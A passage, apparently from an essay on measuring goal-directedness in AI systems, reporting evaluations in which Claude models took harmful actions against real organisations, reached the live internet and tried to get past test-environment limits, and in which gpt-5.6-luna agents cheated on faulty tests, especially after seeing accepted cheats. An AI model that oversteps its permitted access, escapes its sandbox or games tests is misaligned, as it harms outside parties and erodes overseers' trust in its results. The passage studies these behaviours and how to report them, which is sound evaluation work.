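| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | More doubts in its reasoning, but no significant change in its actions |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A plain statement that it was reaching the live internet | It never continued by the same route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of runs |
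| Claude Opus 4.7 | Signs that the company was real | It acted against the company in about 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | About 23%, mostly only reading |
| Unreleased research model | The thought that its target was real, added to its reasoning | It always stopped, compared with 5.5% of runs before |

Opus 4.7 had already written that the company was real, but it assumed the company was taking part in the exercise. An evaluator who varied only how real the target looked might have concluded that the model didn't care whom it harmed, but varying whether the model had permission led to a different conclusion.

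Neither goal fits Mythos 5 perfectly. It avoided real targets when told plainly they were real, but strong hints made little difference. The replays also began from records that already contained harmful steps, and Anthropic acknowledges that this may have made the models more likely to continue. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. Its judgement rests on how the models handled evidence and risk, and doesn't require deciding whether they are agents.

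Anthropic later built simulated versions of the exercises. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the results don't directly show how those two models would treat targets they believed were real.

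The company also examined the training process. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some practice tasks that rewarded stopping at a legitimate obstacle and one without. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers this a mistake. In a later comparison, more varied tasks of this kind lowered the average biased-reasoning score from about 4.1 to 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale. The training process can therefore respond to the incidents by producing a more careful model, while the parameters of the released Mythos 5 stay the same.

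### What a report on goal-directedness should state

These results suggest that a report on whether a system pursues a goal should state at least six things:

- The boundary, because a score for a model with its scaffold may not hold for the model under another scaffold or in a team.
- The variables that the evaluator measured and changed. For Opus 4.7, permission mattered much more than whether the target looked real.
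- The time span. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier.
- The candidate goals, including at least one rival to the goal that the evaluator has in mind.
- The range of environments, and whether any of them would lead systems with different candidate goals to act differently.
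- The baseline, which could be random choice, the best that the system's abilities allow, or the same system under other conditions.

Vaid's experiments can serve as a worked example. Suppose we want to know whether gpt-5.6-luna aims to pass the tests or to solve problems within the rules.

| What to state | First frame | Second frame |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | One session of the model with its tools | A team of 4 or 16 sessions with their shared file |
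| Variables | Whether the code cheats | Also which earlier code each agent saw, and its label |
| Time span | One submission, after at most 20 uses of tools | Three rounds, with frozen parameters |
| Candidate goals | Pass every visible test, or solve the problem within the rules | The same |
| Range of environments | 20 problems, each with one faulty test | 17 such problems, with the sentence about acceptance |
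| Baseline | Random choice between cheating and honest work | The same model working alone |
| Result | 7% cheated | 33% cheated in the first round, as did 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat |

The faulty test is essential, because with correct tests both goals would lead to the same code.

The first frame's baseline makes it possible to calculate MEG for the goal of passing every visible test. If cheating and honest work are the only options, the score for agents working alone is ln 2 − H(0.067), or about 0.45, with a negative sign because they usually did the opposite of what the goal required. For agents that saw an accepted cheat, the score is about 0.47, with a positive sign. The model's behaviour was about equally predictable in both cases but served opposite goals. Random choice is a strange baseline here, since a program that wrote code at random would hardly ever manage to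 cheat.

Evaluators should repeat a test under a second reasonable frame, preferably changing one choice at a time. The two frames in the table differ in both boundary and instructions, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. The finding that 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading the sentence about acceptance helps separate the effect of the instructions from that of the boundary. If the verdict is the same under both frames, readers can rely on it more widely. If it changes, the comparison may show what to fix, such as a misleading sentence in the instructions.

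Zhang and colleagues recommend either testing every model under one disclosed scaffold or varying both the models and the scaffolds. Using a single scaffold takes fewer runs but can't show whether the models' ranking depends on the scaffold.

### Choosing a frame to avoid blame

One objection is that if the verdict depends on the frame, a developer can choose a frame in which there is no problem. It could publish the 7 percent and leave out the 94 percent, or blame a scaffold that another company wrote. It could also say that its model did nothing wrong because the model believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic came fairly close to saying this in its first account of its incidents, although it also said that Mythos 5's conduct fell short of ideal whatever the model believed.

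People can assess harm without settling whether anything is an agent. A thermostat that sticks and burns down a house does the same damage whether or not it has a goal. Anthropic's July account reported that an intruder had reached several hundred rows of one organisation's data. This was true whatever the model had believed, so the organisation could ask for repairs and compensation without a theory of agency.

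But knowing what harm occurred doesn't tell a developer what to fix. Cutting off the internet connection would be enough if that was the only fault, but if the model tends to explain away signs of danger, similar harm could happen elsewhere. Anthropic found some evidence of this tendency in simulated programming tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, where Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its test environment in about 59 percent of runs.

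Two practices make it harder to choose a convenient frame. Evaluators can commit to a frame before they see the results, as Vaid and Starace did by registering their designs in advance. Developers can also let outsiders choose additional frames. Anthropic agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and gave METR access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents.
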